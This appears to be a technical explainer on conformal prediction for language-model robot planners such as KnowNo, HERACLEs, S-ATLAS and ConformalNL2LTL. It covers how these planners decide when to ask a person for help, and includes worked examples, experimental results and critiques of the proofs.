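With a single threshold, one hard step can determine the score of a whole sequence. If most plans contain such a step, the threshold is low at every step and the robot asks for help more often on easy steps too. KnowNo gives every step the same weight, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues, working with trajectories, multiply the error at each time step by its own weight before taking the maximum. They choose the weights on a separate batch of data.

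### Three items, one question

Suppose the model's confidences in the correct options at the three steps of one calibration scenario are 0.90, 0.55 and 0.80. The lowest is 0.55, so the sequence's score is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. Suppose also that this score and the scores from eight more scenarios are the same nine as in the bowl example, from 0.05 to 0.85. With ε = 0.2 the threshold is again 0.60, so the prediction set at each step includes every option with a confidence of at least 0.40.

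The robot now has to sort the carrot, the mango and the donut in that order, so each step has exactly one correct option. The person likes carrots and dislikes mangos and donuts.

| Item | Confidence in blue | Confidence in green | Prediction set | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 0.85 | 0.08 | blue | The robot acts |
| Mango | 0.48 | 0.44 | blue, green | The robot asks, and the person says green |
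| Donut | 0.22 | 0.70 | green | The robot acts |

The three sets combine into two whole plans. The lowest confidence is 0.48 in the plan (blue, blue, green) and 0.44 in the plan (blue, green, green). With five options per step, each of the other 123 sequences contains at least one option with confidence below 0.40. The correct plan is in the set, and the robot needs to ask one question to find it.

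If the model had given the mango 0.62 for the blue plate and 0.30 for the green, the set for that step would have contained only blue, and the robot would have put the mango on the wrong plate without asking. The lowest confidence of any step in the correct plan would have been 0.30, so the set of whole plans would not have contained the correct plan either.

### What happens after a mistake

Every prompt in a calibration sequence is written as if the earlier moves were correct. A deployed robot can make a mistake, and its next prompt may then describe a mango on the blue plate, a situation that no calibration sequence contains. This mismatch might seem to void the guarantee.

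The guarantee still applies because it covers whole plans, not individual steps. In a new scenario, the prompts the robot would receive if it made every move correctly form a sequence that is exchangeable with the calibration sequences. With probability at least 1 − ε, every correct option along this sequence therefore passes the cut-off. The robot starts on the sequence because its first prompt does not depend on any earlier move. At each step, it makes the right move if the prediction set contains only the correct option, or if the set contains others too and the person picks the correct one. Its next prompt then also belongs to the sequence. The robot can leave the sequence only when a set lacks the correct option, and calibration ensures that this happens in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. Once a set lacks the correct option, the plan has already failed, so later sets cannot add to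 the failure rate, and plans succeed with probability at least 1 − ε.

The bound doesn't limit what the robot does after its first mistake. After that, its confidences come from prompts unlike those in the calibration set, and it may continue without asking for help. One misplaced mango and a long series of wrong moves each count as one failure. The argument also assumes that moves have the effects they had in calibration. If the gripper drops the mango, the next prompt may also differ from those in calibration, even though the robot chose correctly.

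Some robots can be calibrated on their own behaviour instead. *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses the minimum over steps for a robot that explores a building to answer a multiple-choice question, such as whether the dishwasher is open. The robot's candidate answers don't affect where it goes, so recordings of its exploration can serve as the calibration sequences. Each question has only one correct answer, so the robot keeps the answers that have passed at every step so far and stops when one remains. If several remain when time runs out, it has to guess because it has no person to ask, and coverage no longer guarantees success. In simulation, it answered only about 60% of the questions correctly even when it used all the time allowed.

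Other systems also use KnowNo's sequence-level calibration. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023) applies it to temporal-logic missions, *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies it to robot teams, and *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applies it to translating natural language into linear temporal logic formulas.

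### Several acceptable options

The example fixed the order of the items, but a person rarely cares which one the robot moves first. The robot can sort three items in six orders, all of them correct. Engineers can't write one fixed list of acceptable options for each step in advance, because the options depend on earlier moves. For example, once the carrot is on its plate, moving the carrot is no longer acceptable.

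Ren and colleagues represent the acceptable plans as a tree that branches wherever more than one option is acceptable. For calibration, they follow a single path through the tree. At each step they take the acceptable option with the highest model confidence and add it to the history. The lowest confidence along this path gives the score. They choose the path by the same rule in every scenario, so independent scenarios still give independent paths, and the proof applies.

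For a new scenario, the prediction sets therefore contain every option on the path with probability at least 1 − ε. If a set on that path contains only one option, the robot stays on the path by executing it.

When the robot asks for help, the person's answer can take it off the path used in calibration. Suppose the set contains "carrot to blue" at 0.50 and "donut to green" at 0.42. Both are acceptable, but the calibrated path starts with the carrot. If the person picks the donut, the robot's next prompt belongs to a path that the engineers did not score for this scenario. The correct option at a later step might then fall below the cut-off, and nothing limits how often this happens.

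To keep the guarantee, the person has to choose the acceptable option that the model ranked highest. KnowNo lists the options in order of confidence and asks the person to pick the first acceptable one. In a single-step task, any acceptable choice would do because no later prompt depends on it. Over several steps, picking a lower-ranked acceptable option can break the assumption behind the guarantee.

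### Sorting toy food

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step method on a real robot arm with 28 toy food items. The simulated person likes 14 and dislikes the other 14, but the prompt includes only five preferences of each kind. For example, it includes the person's liking for pears and dislike of peaches, but not their dislike of mangos. Each scenario has three items, with at least one the person likes and one they dislike.

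The target was 75%. As in the kitchen experiment, Ren and colleagues first tuned Simple Set in simulation to match KnowNo's planning error rate, this time at a nominal error rate of 0.42. They then ran 50 trials of each method on the arm.

| Method | Nominal target | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
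| Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| No Help | – | 41% | 38% | – | 0% | 0% |

Plan success of 76% is very close to the target, but with 50 trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 62% and 87%. Task success was lower than plan success because the gripper failed once with KnowNo and twice with Simple Set.

KnowNo's advantage over Simple Set is clearer when counted in steps than in trials. With three moves per trial, KnowNo asked about 1.7 questions per trial, compared with 2.2 for Simple Set. It asked at least one question in 92% of trials, compared with 100% for Simple Set, a difference of only four trials out of 50. Without tuning, at a nominal error rate of 0.25, Simple Set asked in 87% of steps.

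The task leaves little room to ask for help in fewer than the observed 92% of trials, even for a method meant to limit help. If the items are drawn at random as described, about 96% of scenarios contain at least one item for which the prompt does not reveal the person's preference. The model can guess some of these preferences, for instance that a person who likes celery also likes carrots, but it has no reliable way to tell whether the person feels about mangoes as they do about pears or as they do about peaches.

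### Following a route through a building

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) applies sequence-level calibration to navigation. Its simulated agents receive a written route description and move between viewpoints in scans of real buildings. At each viewpoint, an agent chooses a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. Routes differ in length, and the number of available actions varies between viewpoints. The agents use neural networks trained for navigation, not general language models.

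Episode-normalized conformal prediction (ENCP) scores each route, or episode, by its highest step score. The episodes must be exchangeable, but the steps within an episode may depend on each other in any way. As in KnowNo, an episode's highest score is below the threshold exactly when all its step scores are, so with probability at least 1 − ε the prediction sets contain the correct action at every step. Feliren and colleagues describe this as a counterpart of KnowNo's minimum over steps that also handles routes of varying length.

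The "normalized" part adjusts the cut-off at each step. ENCP divides the usual nonconformity score by 2 − p, where p is the agent's highest confidence at that step. An action with confidence c then enters the set if

1 − c ≤ q̂(2 − p)

With q̂ = 0.45, an action needs a confidence of at least 0.505 when the agent's top choice has 0.9, but only 0.28 when its top choice has 0.4. The sets therefore grow when no action has much higher confidence than the others. The guarantee still holds because the builders fix the formula before calibrating.

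Feliren and colleagues compared ENCP with a threshold computed from pooled steps. They calibrated on routes in buildings that the agents had seen in training and tested on new buildings. The table gives their results for DUET, one of the four navigation networks, on R2R, a standard set of routes. Coverage here is the average share of steps whose set contains the correct action.

| Target | Coverage, pooled steps | Average set size, pooled steps | Coverage, ENCP | Average set size, ENCP |
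|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.4% | 2.6 | 96.5% | 6.7 |
| 80% | 72.9% | 1.4 | 93.6% | 6.1 |
| 70% | 60.8% | 1.0 | 89.7% | 5.2 |

The pooled threshold missed every target, although the change of buildings may explain part of the shortfall. At the 70% target, its sets contained about one action, so an agent using them would almost never ask for help. ENCP exceeded every target, but its target applies to whole routes, and covering an average step is easier. It also needed sets of five to seven actions.

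Feliren and colleagues split routes from the same pool at random 300 times, and average coverage of whole routes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target in every condition they report. When they tested on new buildings, coverage fell below the target in five of the six combinations of network and dataset.

They also simulated asking for help, with the simulator supplying the correct action. DUET completed 71.2% of R2R routes without help. Asking whenever the set held more than eight actions raised completion to 91.1%, with an ask rate of 32.3%. Asking whenever the set held more than one action raised completion to 98.8%, with an ask rate of 68.7%.

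Feliren and colleagues point out that ENCP's coverage guarantee does not extend to these assisted runs. They calibrated ENCP on runs in which the agent acted without help, and each answer from the simulator may send the agent along a route it would not have taken alone. KnowNo avoids this problem by calibrating on sequences of correct moves and asking for help whenever a set is not a singleton. The robot therefore stays on a correct sequence until a set omits the correct option. An agent that asks only about sets of more than eight actions can leave the correct sequence even when every set contains the right action, because it may pick a wrong one from a smaller set.

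## HERACLEs and S-ATLAS: temporal logic missions and robot teams

Long plans are hard for KnowNo because it scores a whole plan by its lowest confidence at any step. Two planners from Yiannis Kantaros's group at Washington University in St Louis score plans the same way but give the language model smaller problems. HERACLEs starts from a mission written as a temporal logic formula and uses conventional planning software to order its parts. S-ATLAS plans for a team of robots and splits each joint decision into one decision per robot.

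### A formula made of sentences

Suppose a robot has to deliver a pen to location D, but only after it has delivered a drink or an apple to location E. In *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, which introduces HERACLEs, the user writes this mission as

◇pen ∧ (¬pen U (drink ∨ apple))

Each atomic proposition stands for an English sentence. For example, "drink" is true once the robot has completed the sub-task "deliver a drink to E". The user specifies the logic between sub-tasks but describes each sub-task in English, so the language model has to work out what counts as a drink, where to find one and whether to open the fridge first.

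An ordinary LTL formula would need separate propositions for reaching an object, gripping it, reaching the destination and releasing the object. For a mission with four deliveries and one ordering rule, the group counts 16 propositions and 46 operators, compared with 4 and 10 when a single sentence describes each delivery. The user still has to know temporal logic, but the group's later *ConformalNL2LTL* produces the formula from a spoken or written command.

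HERACLEs accepts only formulas that a robot can satisfy in a finite number of steps, which excludes the operator □. Permanent bans therefore have to be replaced with temporary ones. In the bowl command, □¬s ("never go near the stove") would become ¬s U m, a ban that ends when the bowl is in the microwave.

### How the automaton chooses the next sub-task

Before the mission starts, software converts the formula into a finite automaton, a graph whose nodes are stages of the mission. Completing a sub-task moves the mission along an edge to another stage. The pen mission has three stages on the way to success.

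| Stage | Sub-tasks that make progress | Must not happen yet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing delivered | Drink to E, or apple to E | Pen to D |
| Drink or apple delivered | Pen to D | – |
| Pen delivered too | None, the mission is complete | – |

At each stage, the planning software picks one sub-task that makes progress and lists the sub-tasks that must not happen in the meantime. It looks only one sub-task ahead, which takes about 27 microseconds. This works only if completing one sub-task never makes another impossible. Software that plans the whole sequence in advance could drop this assumption, but it would take longer.

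The language model then chooses the robot's actions for that sub-task. Its prompt contains the available actions, the locations of objects, the sub-task, anything to avoid and the actions chosen so far. KnowNo has the model write a few options, but HERACLEs scores every combination of action and object, using one query for each. The group's main test had 17 combinations. Scoring every combination removes the need for a "not listed here" option, provided that the robot's fixed list of actions is rich enough for the task.

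The robot carries out each action as soon as it chooses it and adds what its sensors detect to the next prompt. In the tests, each sub-task had seven action slots, and the robot could fill unused ones with "remain idle".

Calibration follows KnowNo's method for sequences, so a single cut-off applies to every action in the mission. If several actions pass, the robot first requests a different sub-task from the planning software that also makes progress. If there is none, it shows the passing actions to a person, who picks the correct one or halts the robot.

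In the pen mission, the robot might start with the drink and find that two actions pass, because there are drinks in two places. The planning software then switches the robot to the apple, so nobody has to answer a question. It also switches when an obstacle blocks the robot's path. In one simulation, the robot had to deliver either of two cans of Coke, and when it found the first can blocked, it went for the second.

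Switching sub-tasks cannot help when every remaining one has the same ambiguity. The group gave the robot two sub-tasks, both worded "bring a drink to location C", in a room with water and Coke. Going to the water and going to a Coke both passed the cut-off, and there was no unambiguous sub-task to switch to, so the robot asked the user.

As printed, the algorithm asks for help only when the prediction set contains two or more actions, so it does not handle an empty set. The group states that the top-ranked action always belongs to the set, but that is true only if its confidence exceeds the cut-off. The theorem requires help whenever the set does not contain exactly one action, so builders should make the planner ask for help when the set is empty too.

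### What the logic guarantees

The theorem for HERACLEs says that the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new missions, averaged over the draw of the calibration set. It assumes that:

- calibration missions and new missions are independent draws from one distribution, and all of them are feasible;
- the planning software always finds a suitable sequence of sub-tasks if one exists;
- the robot carries out every action without error;
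- the person always gives the correct answer.

Under these assumptions, the planning software introduces no errors. It never assigns the pen before the drink or the apple, however poor the language model is. The chosen actions determine whether the robot delivers the drink, and only the coverage guarantee applies to them.

The logic determines the order in which the software assigns sub-tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot carries them out in that order. A ban such as "do not deliver the pen yet" reaches the language model as a sentence in the prompt. If the model sends the robot to deliver the pen on its way to the apple, the mission violates the formula even though the software assigned everything in the right order. Coverage limits how often this happens, as it does for other wrong actions. A program that checked each action against the ban before the robot moved could rule out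 some of these violations by logic alone.

### How much the formula helps

The group first compared planners without help from people, so each robot always took the action with the highest confidence. They sampled 111 missions, of which 25 had one delivery, 15 had two and 71 had four to six. The main baseline was SayCan, an earlier planner from Google that also scores every action. The group translated each mission's formula into English by hand and gave SayCan the whole mission in that form. The table gives the share of missions with a correct plan.

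| Language model | Planner | One delivery | Two deliveries | Four to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | HERACLEs | 96% | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5 | SayCan | 96% | 40% | 14% |
| Llama 2-13b | HERACLEs | 86% | 81% | 80% |
| Llama 2-13b | SayCan | 86% | 18% | 10% |
| Llama 3-8b | HERACLEs | 88% | 91% | 90% |
| Llama 3-8b | SayCan | 88% | 36% | 18% |

HERACLEs and SayCan tied on single deliveries because there was nothing to split into subtasks. On longer missions, HERACLEs stayed accurate while SayCan lost most of its accuracy. Two other baselines, in which the model writes its own actions, did no better than SayCan in any group of missions. But HERACLEs had an advantage because a person had already stated the order of the subtasks exactly in a formula, whereas the other planners had to extract it from English.

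The group then enabled help requests and compared HERACLEs with KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues had designed for missions given in English. Both methods used the same calibration and test missions.

| Language model | Target | Success, HERACLEs | Help rate, HERACLEs | Help rate, KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13b | 90% | 93.3% | 9% | 81% |
| Llama 2-13b | 95% | 97.2% | 12% | 87% |
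| Llama 3-8b | 90% | 91.0% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3-8b | 95% | 98.1% | 24% | 71% |

The group does not define whether these help rates count decisions or missions, but they probably count decisions. With Llama 2-13b, help raised success from 81% to 97%. Answers in only 12% of missions could not have produced that 16-point gain unless switching sub-tasks accounted for the rest. If the rates count decisions, a mission with four deliveries and 28 action slots would need two or three questions at a help rate of 9%.

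A more accurate model did not always ask for help less often. Llama 3-8b got 90% of missions right without help, compared with 81% for Llama 2-13b, but it asked for help about twice as often. The cut-off depends on how much confidence a model gives to correct actions in the calibration missions where that confidence is lowest, which can't be inferred from the accuracy of its first choices. GPT-3.5 had a help rate of only 2.6% at the 95% target.

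The clearest evidence for splitting missions comes from a small experiment that varied only the formula for one mission, delivering four objects in any order. With one proposition per object, Llama 2-13b had an average help rate of 10% at a 90% target. Combining two deliveries into one proposition raised the rate to 35%, combining three raised it to 50%, and combining all four raised it to 85%. In the last case the planning software has nothing to order, so HERACLEs works like KnowNo. These are averages over only ten trials of one mission, but the increase is large and steady.

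All success rates in the help table were above target, but they are averages over many calibration sets. The group collected 20 new calibration missions for each test mission and repeated the procedure 100 times. With a single set of 20 and a 90% target, true coverage has a 39% chance of being below 90% and a 7% chance of being below 80%.

These results come from simulation. The published version of *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* adds trials on a TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled robot with an arm.

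### Robots that decide in turn

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot can take 28 actions, two robots have 784 joint actions at every time step, and fifteen have about 5 × 10²¹. A planner that treats the team as one robot would have to score every joint action.

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* avoids this with S-ATLAS, in which the robots choose one after another. Each robot's language model scores its 28 actions, and the robot adds its choice to the prompt before passing the prompt to the next robot. For fifteen robots this takes 15 × 28 = 420 queries per time step. The robots start moving only when the whole plan is complete, so they ask a person any questions beforehand.

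S-ATLAS missions are written in English instead of temporal logic. A user might ask the robots to "deliver the bread, apple and tomato to the table", and perhaps add a rule that robot 1 must never pick up a knife. The language models have to work out which robot does what, in which order, and how to obey the rule. Everything the automaton handled in HERACLEs therefore depends on coverage in S-ATLAS.

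S-ATLAS uses one threshold for the joint plan. If N robots plan for H time steps, the plan consists of H × N consecutive decisions, which S-ATLAS treats as a single KnowNo sequence. Each robot can therefore apply the threshold to its own options, and the person can see which robot is unsure.

Robots again seek help in two stages. A robot whose set contains several actions first asks the team to redo the current time step in a different order. If no order leaves every robot with a single action after up to W tries, the robot asks a person. The user chooses W, and setting it to 0 makes the robot ask a person immediately.

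The theorem guarantees that the team completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new missions. Its assumptions are nearly the same as for HERACLEs: missions are feasible and drawn independently from one distribution, the robots carry out actions without error, and the person answers correctly when asked for help. As with KnowNo, the person must also choose the acceptable action that the model ranked highest. The plan also relies on the robots knowing where all objects are and on nothing moving unexpectedly.

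### Two robots, an apple and some bread

Suppose two robots stand at a kitchen door and a person says "pick up the apple and the bread". With two robots and two time steps, the plan has four decisions. Suppose also that nine calibration missions gave the same scores as in the bowl example, so at ε = 0.2 an action needs a confidence of at least 0.40. With W = 0, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Time step | Robot | Highest confidences | Prediction set | What happens |
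|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Go to apple 0.48, go to bread 0.44 | Both | The person picks the apple |
| 1 | 2 | Go to bread 0.83, go to apple 0.09 | Go to bread | Robot 2 takes the bread |
| 2 | 1 | Grab apple 0.91 | Grab apple | Robot 1 takes the action |
| 2 | 2 | Grab bread 0.87 | Grab bread | Robot 2 takes the action |

Robot 2 is confident because its prompt already includes robot 1's choice. The team asked one question in four decisions, and the answer didn't affect the mission because either robot could have fetched either item. Dividing work among identical robots creates many such ties, and conformal prediction can't distinguish them from choices that matter.

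With W = 1, the robots would first redo the time step with robot 2 choosing first. If robot 2 gave 0.62 to the bread and 0.30 to the apple, it would take the bread, robot 1 would take the apple, and neither would need to ask for help. The group tried this on five three-robot missions in which GPT-3.5 had produced sets with more than one action, and changing the order gave singletons in two of them. In one, robot 1's set had included both going to a water bottle and going to the closed fridge that contained it. When robot 2 chose first, its set contained only the fridge.

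### The risk of trying again

Redoing a step saves questions but weakens the argument for the guarantee. Suppose each mission has one time step, the error rate is 10%, and one retry is allowed. In 100 missions, the first order might leave out a correct action in 10. In 40 others, the sets might contain the correct actions along with wrong ones, and a person would have resolved all 40 if asked. If the robots try a second order instead, its sets may each contain a single action, with at least one of those actions wrong, and the team then acts without asking. The second order can also miss a correct action in 10 of the 100 missions, and all 10 could be among those 40. The safe bound on the failure rate is therefore 20%, twice the target.

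The group argues that new orders preserve coverage because calibration missions may use varying orders too. This justifies drawing an order at random, but not keeping one because its prediction sets turned out to be singletons, since confident mistakes produce singletons as easily as correct plans do.

The same concern applies when HERACLEs switches sub-tasks. Its success rates stayed above target with the switching algorithm, so any loss was too small to bring them below it. The main success test of S-ATLAS used W = 0, so it could not reveal the problem. Builders who want the full guarantee can have the planner ask a person at the first uncertain decision, or calibrate on a procedure that includes the retries.

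### Bigger teams and longer plans

The group tested S-ATLAS on 110 household missions in a simulator, with 1 to 15 robots. They drew 30 new calibration missions for each test mission and repeated the procedure 50 times. With GPT-3.5, the robots succeeded in 94.6% of missions when the target success rate was 90%, and in 96.6% when it was 95%.

The share of decisions that needed help varied widely between models. At the 90% and 95% targets, it was 4.4% and 8.1% for GPT-3.5, 8.9% and 15.6% for Llama 3-8b, and 25% and 40% for Llama 2-7b. The group's *CoFineLLM* fine-tunes the model itself.

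A low help rate per decision can still mean several questions per mission. Fifteen robots planning four steps each make 60 decisions, which would lead to an average of between two and three questions at a 4.4% help rate and 24 at 40%. A single robot planning 15 steps at 4.4% would ask less than one question on average.

As in longer KnowNo plans, more decisions make the cut-off more lenient. If errors were independent and equally common across decisions, 90% overall coverage would require 99.3% coverage at each of 15 decisions, or 99.8% at each of 60. The group reports help rates only for all team sizes combined, so the effect on how often the planner asks for help remains unmeasured. They do report how accuracy without help changes with team size.

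| Robots | Missions | Most time steps | Decisions | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3-8b | Llama 2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 15 | 15 | 92.5% | 70% | 52% |
| 3 | 55 | 9 | 27 | 83.3% | 55.6% | 20% |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 40 | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| 15 | 8 | 4 | 60 | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 did better with ten robots than with three. The group attributes this to shorter plans, since ten robots can work in parallel and finish in four steps. These missions also had at most eight sub-tasks, so some robots could stay idle. With fifteen robots and ten sub-tasks, both Llama models failed every mission, though the test included only eight missions.

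The guarantee applies to the success rate over all missions, not to each team size separately. A 90% target allows 11 failures in 110 missions, so all eight missions with fifteen robots could fail and the overall rate would still meet the target. Someone who plans to deploy fifteen robots should calibrate on missions with fifteen robots.

The group also compared S-ATLAS with a planner that scores joint actions, on 20 missions with two robots. At a 90% target, S-ATLAS needed help with 29% of its decisions using Llama 2-7b and 8% using Llama 3-8b. The joint planner needed help with 88% and 30%, and it took 23 to 24 minutes per plan, compared with 3 to 4 for S-ATLAS. The help rates are not quite comparable, because S-ATLAS makes two decisions per time step and the joint planner makes one. But even if the two robots were never uncertain in the same step, S-ATLAS would need help in at most 58%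 and 16% of time steps, still well below the joint planner's rates.

A joint planner could save time by having the model write four joint actions, as KnowNo does for one robot. With GPT-3.5, the list contained a valid joint action in 95% of planning steps for one robot, 85% for two, 48% for three and 20% for ten. Asking for ten options instead of four left the three-robot figure at 48%. When the list has no valid joint action, the correct choice is "not listed here", and a person would have to work out the next move for the whole team.

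## ConformalNL2LTL: translating a command into a formula piece by piece

ConformalNL2LTL translates an English command into the kind of temporal logic formula that HERACLEs users have to write by hand. Kantaros's group and Jyotirmoy Deshmukh of the University of Southern California published *ConformalNL2LTL* in 2025. In 2026 they revised it and added a second language model, which resolves most of the doubts that previously went to the user.

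KnowNo and HERACLEs choose from a list of options, but no list could hold every formula a command might need. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCP-NL2TL* that a prediction set of whole formulas would also be hard to use, because a planner executes one formula and cannot choose among several. ConformalNL2LTL therefore writes a single formula from left to right. At each step the language model supplies the next operator or atomic proposition, and the system resolves any doubt about it before moving on. The formula is a sequence of choices, so KnowNo's calibration for sequences applies.

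### Ten answers for each symbol

The group's example is the command "Pick up the red box and place it in the storage area". The correct formula is

◇(p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd))

Here p_red_box means that the robot picks up the red box, storage means that the robot is in the storage area, and pd means that it puts down whatever it is carrying. Not counting parentheses, the formula has seven symbols. An eighth answer, a slash, ends the translation.

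The user supplies only the command and a list of the robot's skills, and the model works out the propositions from these. Its prompt contains the permitted operators, strict rules for naming propositions, a few solved examples, the command and the formula so far. The bare name of an object or place means the robot is near it, and the prefix "p_" means the robot picks up the object. If a scene has several boxes, each gets a number, as in p_box_1.

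At every step, the system sends the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o m times (m = 10 in most of the experiments) and turns the answers into confidence scores.

1. It drops any answer that uses an operator not on the list, breaks the naming rules or contains more than one symbol.
2. It merges synonyms. A separate model converts the names into vectors, and two propositions count as one if the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds 0.75. Propositions with different numbers, such as box_1 and package_2, never merge.
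3. It divides the number of times each remaining answer came up by the number of valid answers. This frequency serves as the confidence.

Suppose the formula so far is "◇(" and GPT-4o returns p_red_box five times, storage twice, and p_red_crate, pick_red_box and "p_red_box ∧ storage" once each. The system drops pick_red_box because it breaks the naming rules and "p_red_box ∧ storage" because it contains several symbols, which leaves eight valid answers. If the system merges p_red_crate with p_red_box, the merged answer accounts for six of the eight, a frequency of 0.75, and storage has a frequency of 0.25.

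Dividing by the number of valid answers alone ignores how many were invalid. If nine of ten answers are invalid, the tenth gets a frequency of 1, the same as if all ten had agreed. Coverage still holds because calibration uses the same rule, but the system treats a model that can hardly follow the instructions as if it were certain.

### Frequency as a measure of confidence

The system counts answers because many commercial models do not disclose token probabilities. *API Is Enough* (2024) had already used frequency this way for single questions, after finding that more frequent answers also had a higher real probability on average. In *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025), an uncertainty score based on frequencies separated right from wrong answers about as well as one based on token probabilities. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the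 frequency-based score did 1.2% better on average across six models. These results may not carry over to translation, where the model has to come up with the correct answer instead of choosing it from a list.

Frequencies are also coarse, since ten valid answers allow only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *API Is Enough* notes that scores based on frequency alone cluster at a few values. The threshold is always one of the calibration scores, so it moves in the same steps. A slightly stricter target may leave the threshold unchanged or lower the requirement from four matching answers to three.

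The coverage argument requires the set to include every answer with a frequency of at least 1 − q̂. For individual steps, the rule printed in the 2025 version of *ConformalNL2LTL* includes only answers with a frequency of more than 1 − q̂. This would rarely matter with token probabilities, since exact ties are rare. But frequencies bunch, so correct answers will often land exactly on the cut-off, and the printed rule would exclude them.

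When the group reduced m from ten queries to five, using GPT-4o alone and a 95% target, the share of commands that needed the user's help rose from 30% to 58%, while success stayed at about 95%. A poorer confidence score usually leads to more requests for help at about the same success rate.

### A second model before the user

In the 2025 version, the system asked the user whenever a prediction set contained more than one answer. The revised version first consults another language model, DeepSeek-V3. At each step, the revised system proceeds as follows.

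1. GPT-4o's answers with a frequency of at least 1 − q̂ form its prediction set. If the set has one member, the system adds that symbol to the formula.
2. If the set has several members, DeepSeek-V3 receives the same prompt ten times, and the same cut-off gives a set for it too.
3. The system keeps the answers that are in both sets. If one remains, it adds that symbol.
4. If several remain, the user picks the correct one.

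The table follows the red-box command through three of its steps, with invented frequencies and a cut-off of 0.2.

| Formula so far | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | ◇ 1.0 | Not consulted | The system adds ◇ |
| ◇( | p_red_box 0.75, storage 0.25 | p_red_box 1.0 | The system adds p_red_box |
| ◇(p_red_box ∧ | ◇ 0.6, storage 0.4 | ◇ 0.7, storage 0.3 | The user picks ◇ |

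The user's choice in the last row changes the mission. Choosing storage instead of ◇ would require the robot to be in the storage area when it picks up the box. A person has to read temporal logic to see this, so the 2025 version describes the helper as an expert user. ConformalNL2LTL writes the formulas, but this user must still sometimes read unfinished ones.

Many commands have several correct formulas. For example, the red-box formula means the same whether it contains pd ∧ storage or storage ∧ pd. Like KnowNo, ConformalNL2LTL uses the correct answer that GPT-4o returns most often at each step, so the system has to show the user how often GPT-4o returned each answer.

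Generating the red-box formula takes 80 queries to GPT-4o, plus ten to DeepSeek-V3 at every unclear step. Calibration requires querying both models at every step, so a formula of this length takes 160 queries, and 200 such commands take 32,000.

### Why intersecting the sets keeps the coverage

Intersecting two prediction sets normally lowers coverage. If each model were calibrated separately at 95%, GPT-4o's sets could lack a correct symbol for 5% of commands and DeepSeek-V3's sets for a different 5%. The intersections would be guaranteed to contain the whole correct formula for only 90% of commands.

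The group avoids this loss by giving both models one joint score. An engineer builds the correct formula for each calibration command symbol by symbol, so that every prompt contains the correct formula up to that point, and both models answer every prompt. Let sₖ be the correct answer at step k, H the number of steps, and F₁(sₖ) and F₂(sₖ) its frequencies with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The confidence for the whole command is the lowest of all these frequencies:

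F = min { F₁(s₁), F₂(s₁), …, F₁(s_H), F₂(s_H) }

The nonconformity score is 1 − F, and the threshold q̂ is the calibration score at the usual rank. With 200 calibration commands, that is the 191st smallest score for a 95% target, the 195th for 97% and the 199th for 99%.

For a new command, F is at least 1 − q̂ with probability at least 1 − ε. When it is, every correct answer reaches the cut-off with both models, so GPT-4o's set contains the correct symbol at the first step. If the set contains nothing else, the system adds that symbol. Otherwise, the system intersects the set with DeepSeek-V3's, which also contains the correct symbol. If the correct symbol is the only one left, the system adds it; if not, the user picks it. The next prompt then contains a correct partial formula, as in calibration, and the same reasoning applies until the slash ends the formula. The translation is therefore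 correct for at least a fraction 1 − ε of commands.

Like KnowNo's guarantee, the theorem assumes that commands are independent and that the user answers correctly. It also requires the same m and the same similarity threshold for synonyms in calibration and in use, since changing either changes the frequencies. The proof counts an empty set as a failure.

With the joint score, the cut-off can only fall or stay the same, because the lowest frequency over two models is never higher than the lowest over one. GPT-4o's sets can therefore only grow or stay the same. Adding DeepSeek-V3 reduces the number of questions only if it rules out more wrong answers than the lower cut-off lets in. This depends on the two models being unsure about different things, since the intersection would remove nothing if both split their answers in the same way at every step.

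However, the proof is somewhat conservative. Calibration counts DeepSeek-V3's frequency at every step, although the system uses DeepSeek-V3 only when GPT-4o's set has several members. A command can therefore fail the joint score and still be translated correctly, if the low frequency came from DeepSeek-V3 at a step where GPT-4o's set had only one member.

As with KnowNo, the guarantee is an average over many calibration sets. With a 99% target and a single calibration set of 200 commands, the true coverage has a 40% chance of being below 99% and a 9% chance of being below 98%, ignoring ties.

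### Correct answers that no query returns

Sometimes none of a model's ten answers is correct. During calibration, the engineer then types in the correct symbol, which gets a frequency of 0, so the command's score is 1, the highest possible. At a 99% target, two such commands among the 200 are enough to make the 199th smallest score 1, and therefore q̂ = 1. At a 97% target, six are needed, and at 95%, ten.

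With q̂ = 1, an answer enters the prediction set if its frequency is at least 0. In a footnote, *ConformalNL2LTL* describes the set in this case as containing all possible combinations of the model's outputs. This is right by the general recipe, because every possible answer meets the threshold, and a set of all answers is certain to include the correct one.

But the algorithm builds each set by filtering the answers that the queries returned, so a symbol that no query returned cannot enter the set, however lenient the threshold. One step of the proof assumes that an answer is in the prediction set exactly when its frequency is at least 1 − q̂. This is true when q̂ is below 1, because an unsampled answer has a frequency of 0 and fails both conditions. At q̂ = 1, an unsampled answer meets the frequency condition but is still not in the set, so the proof fails.

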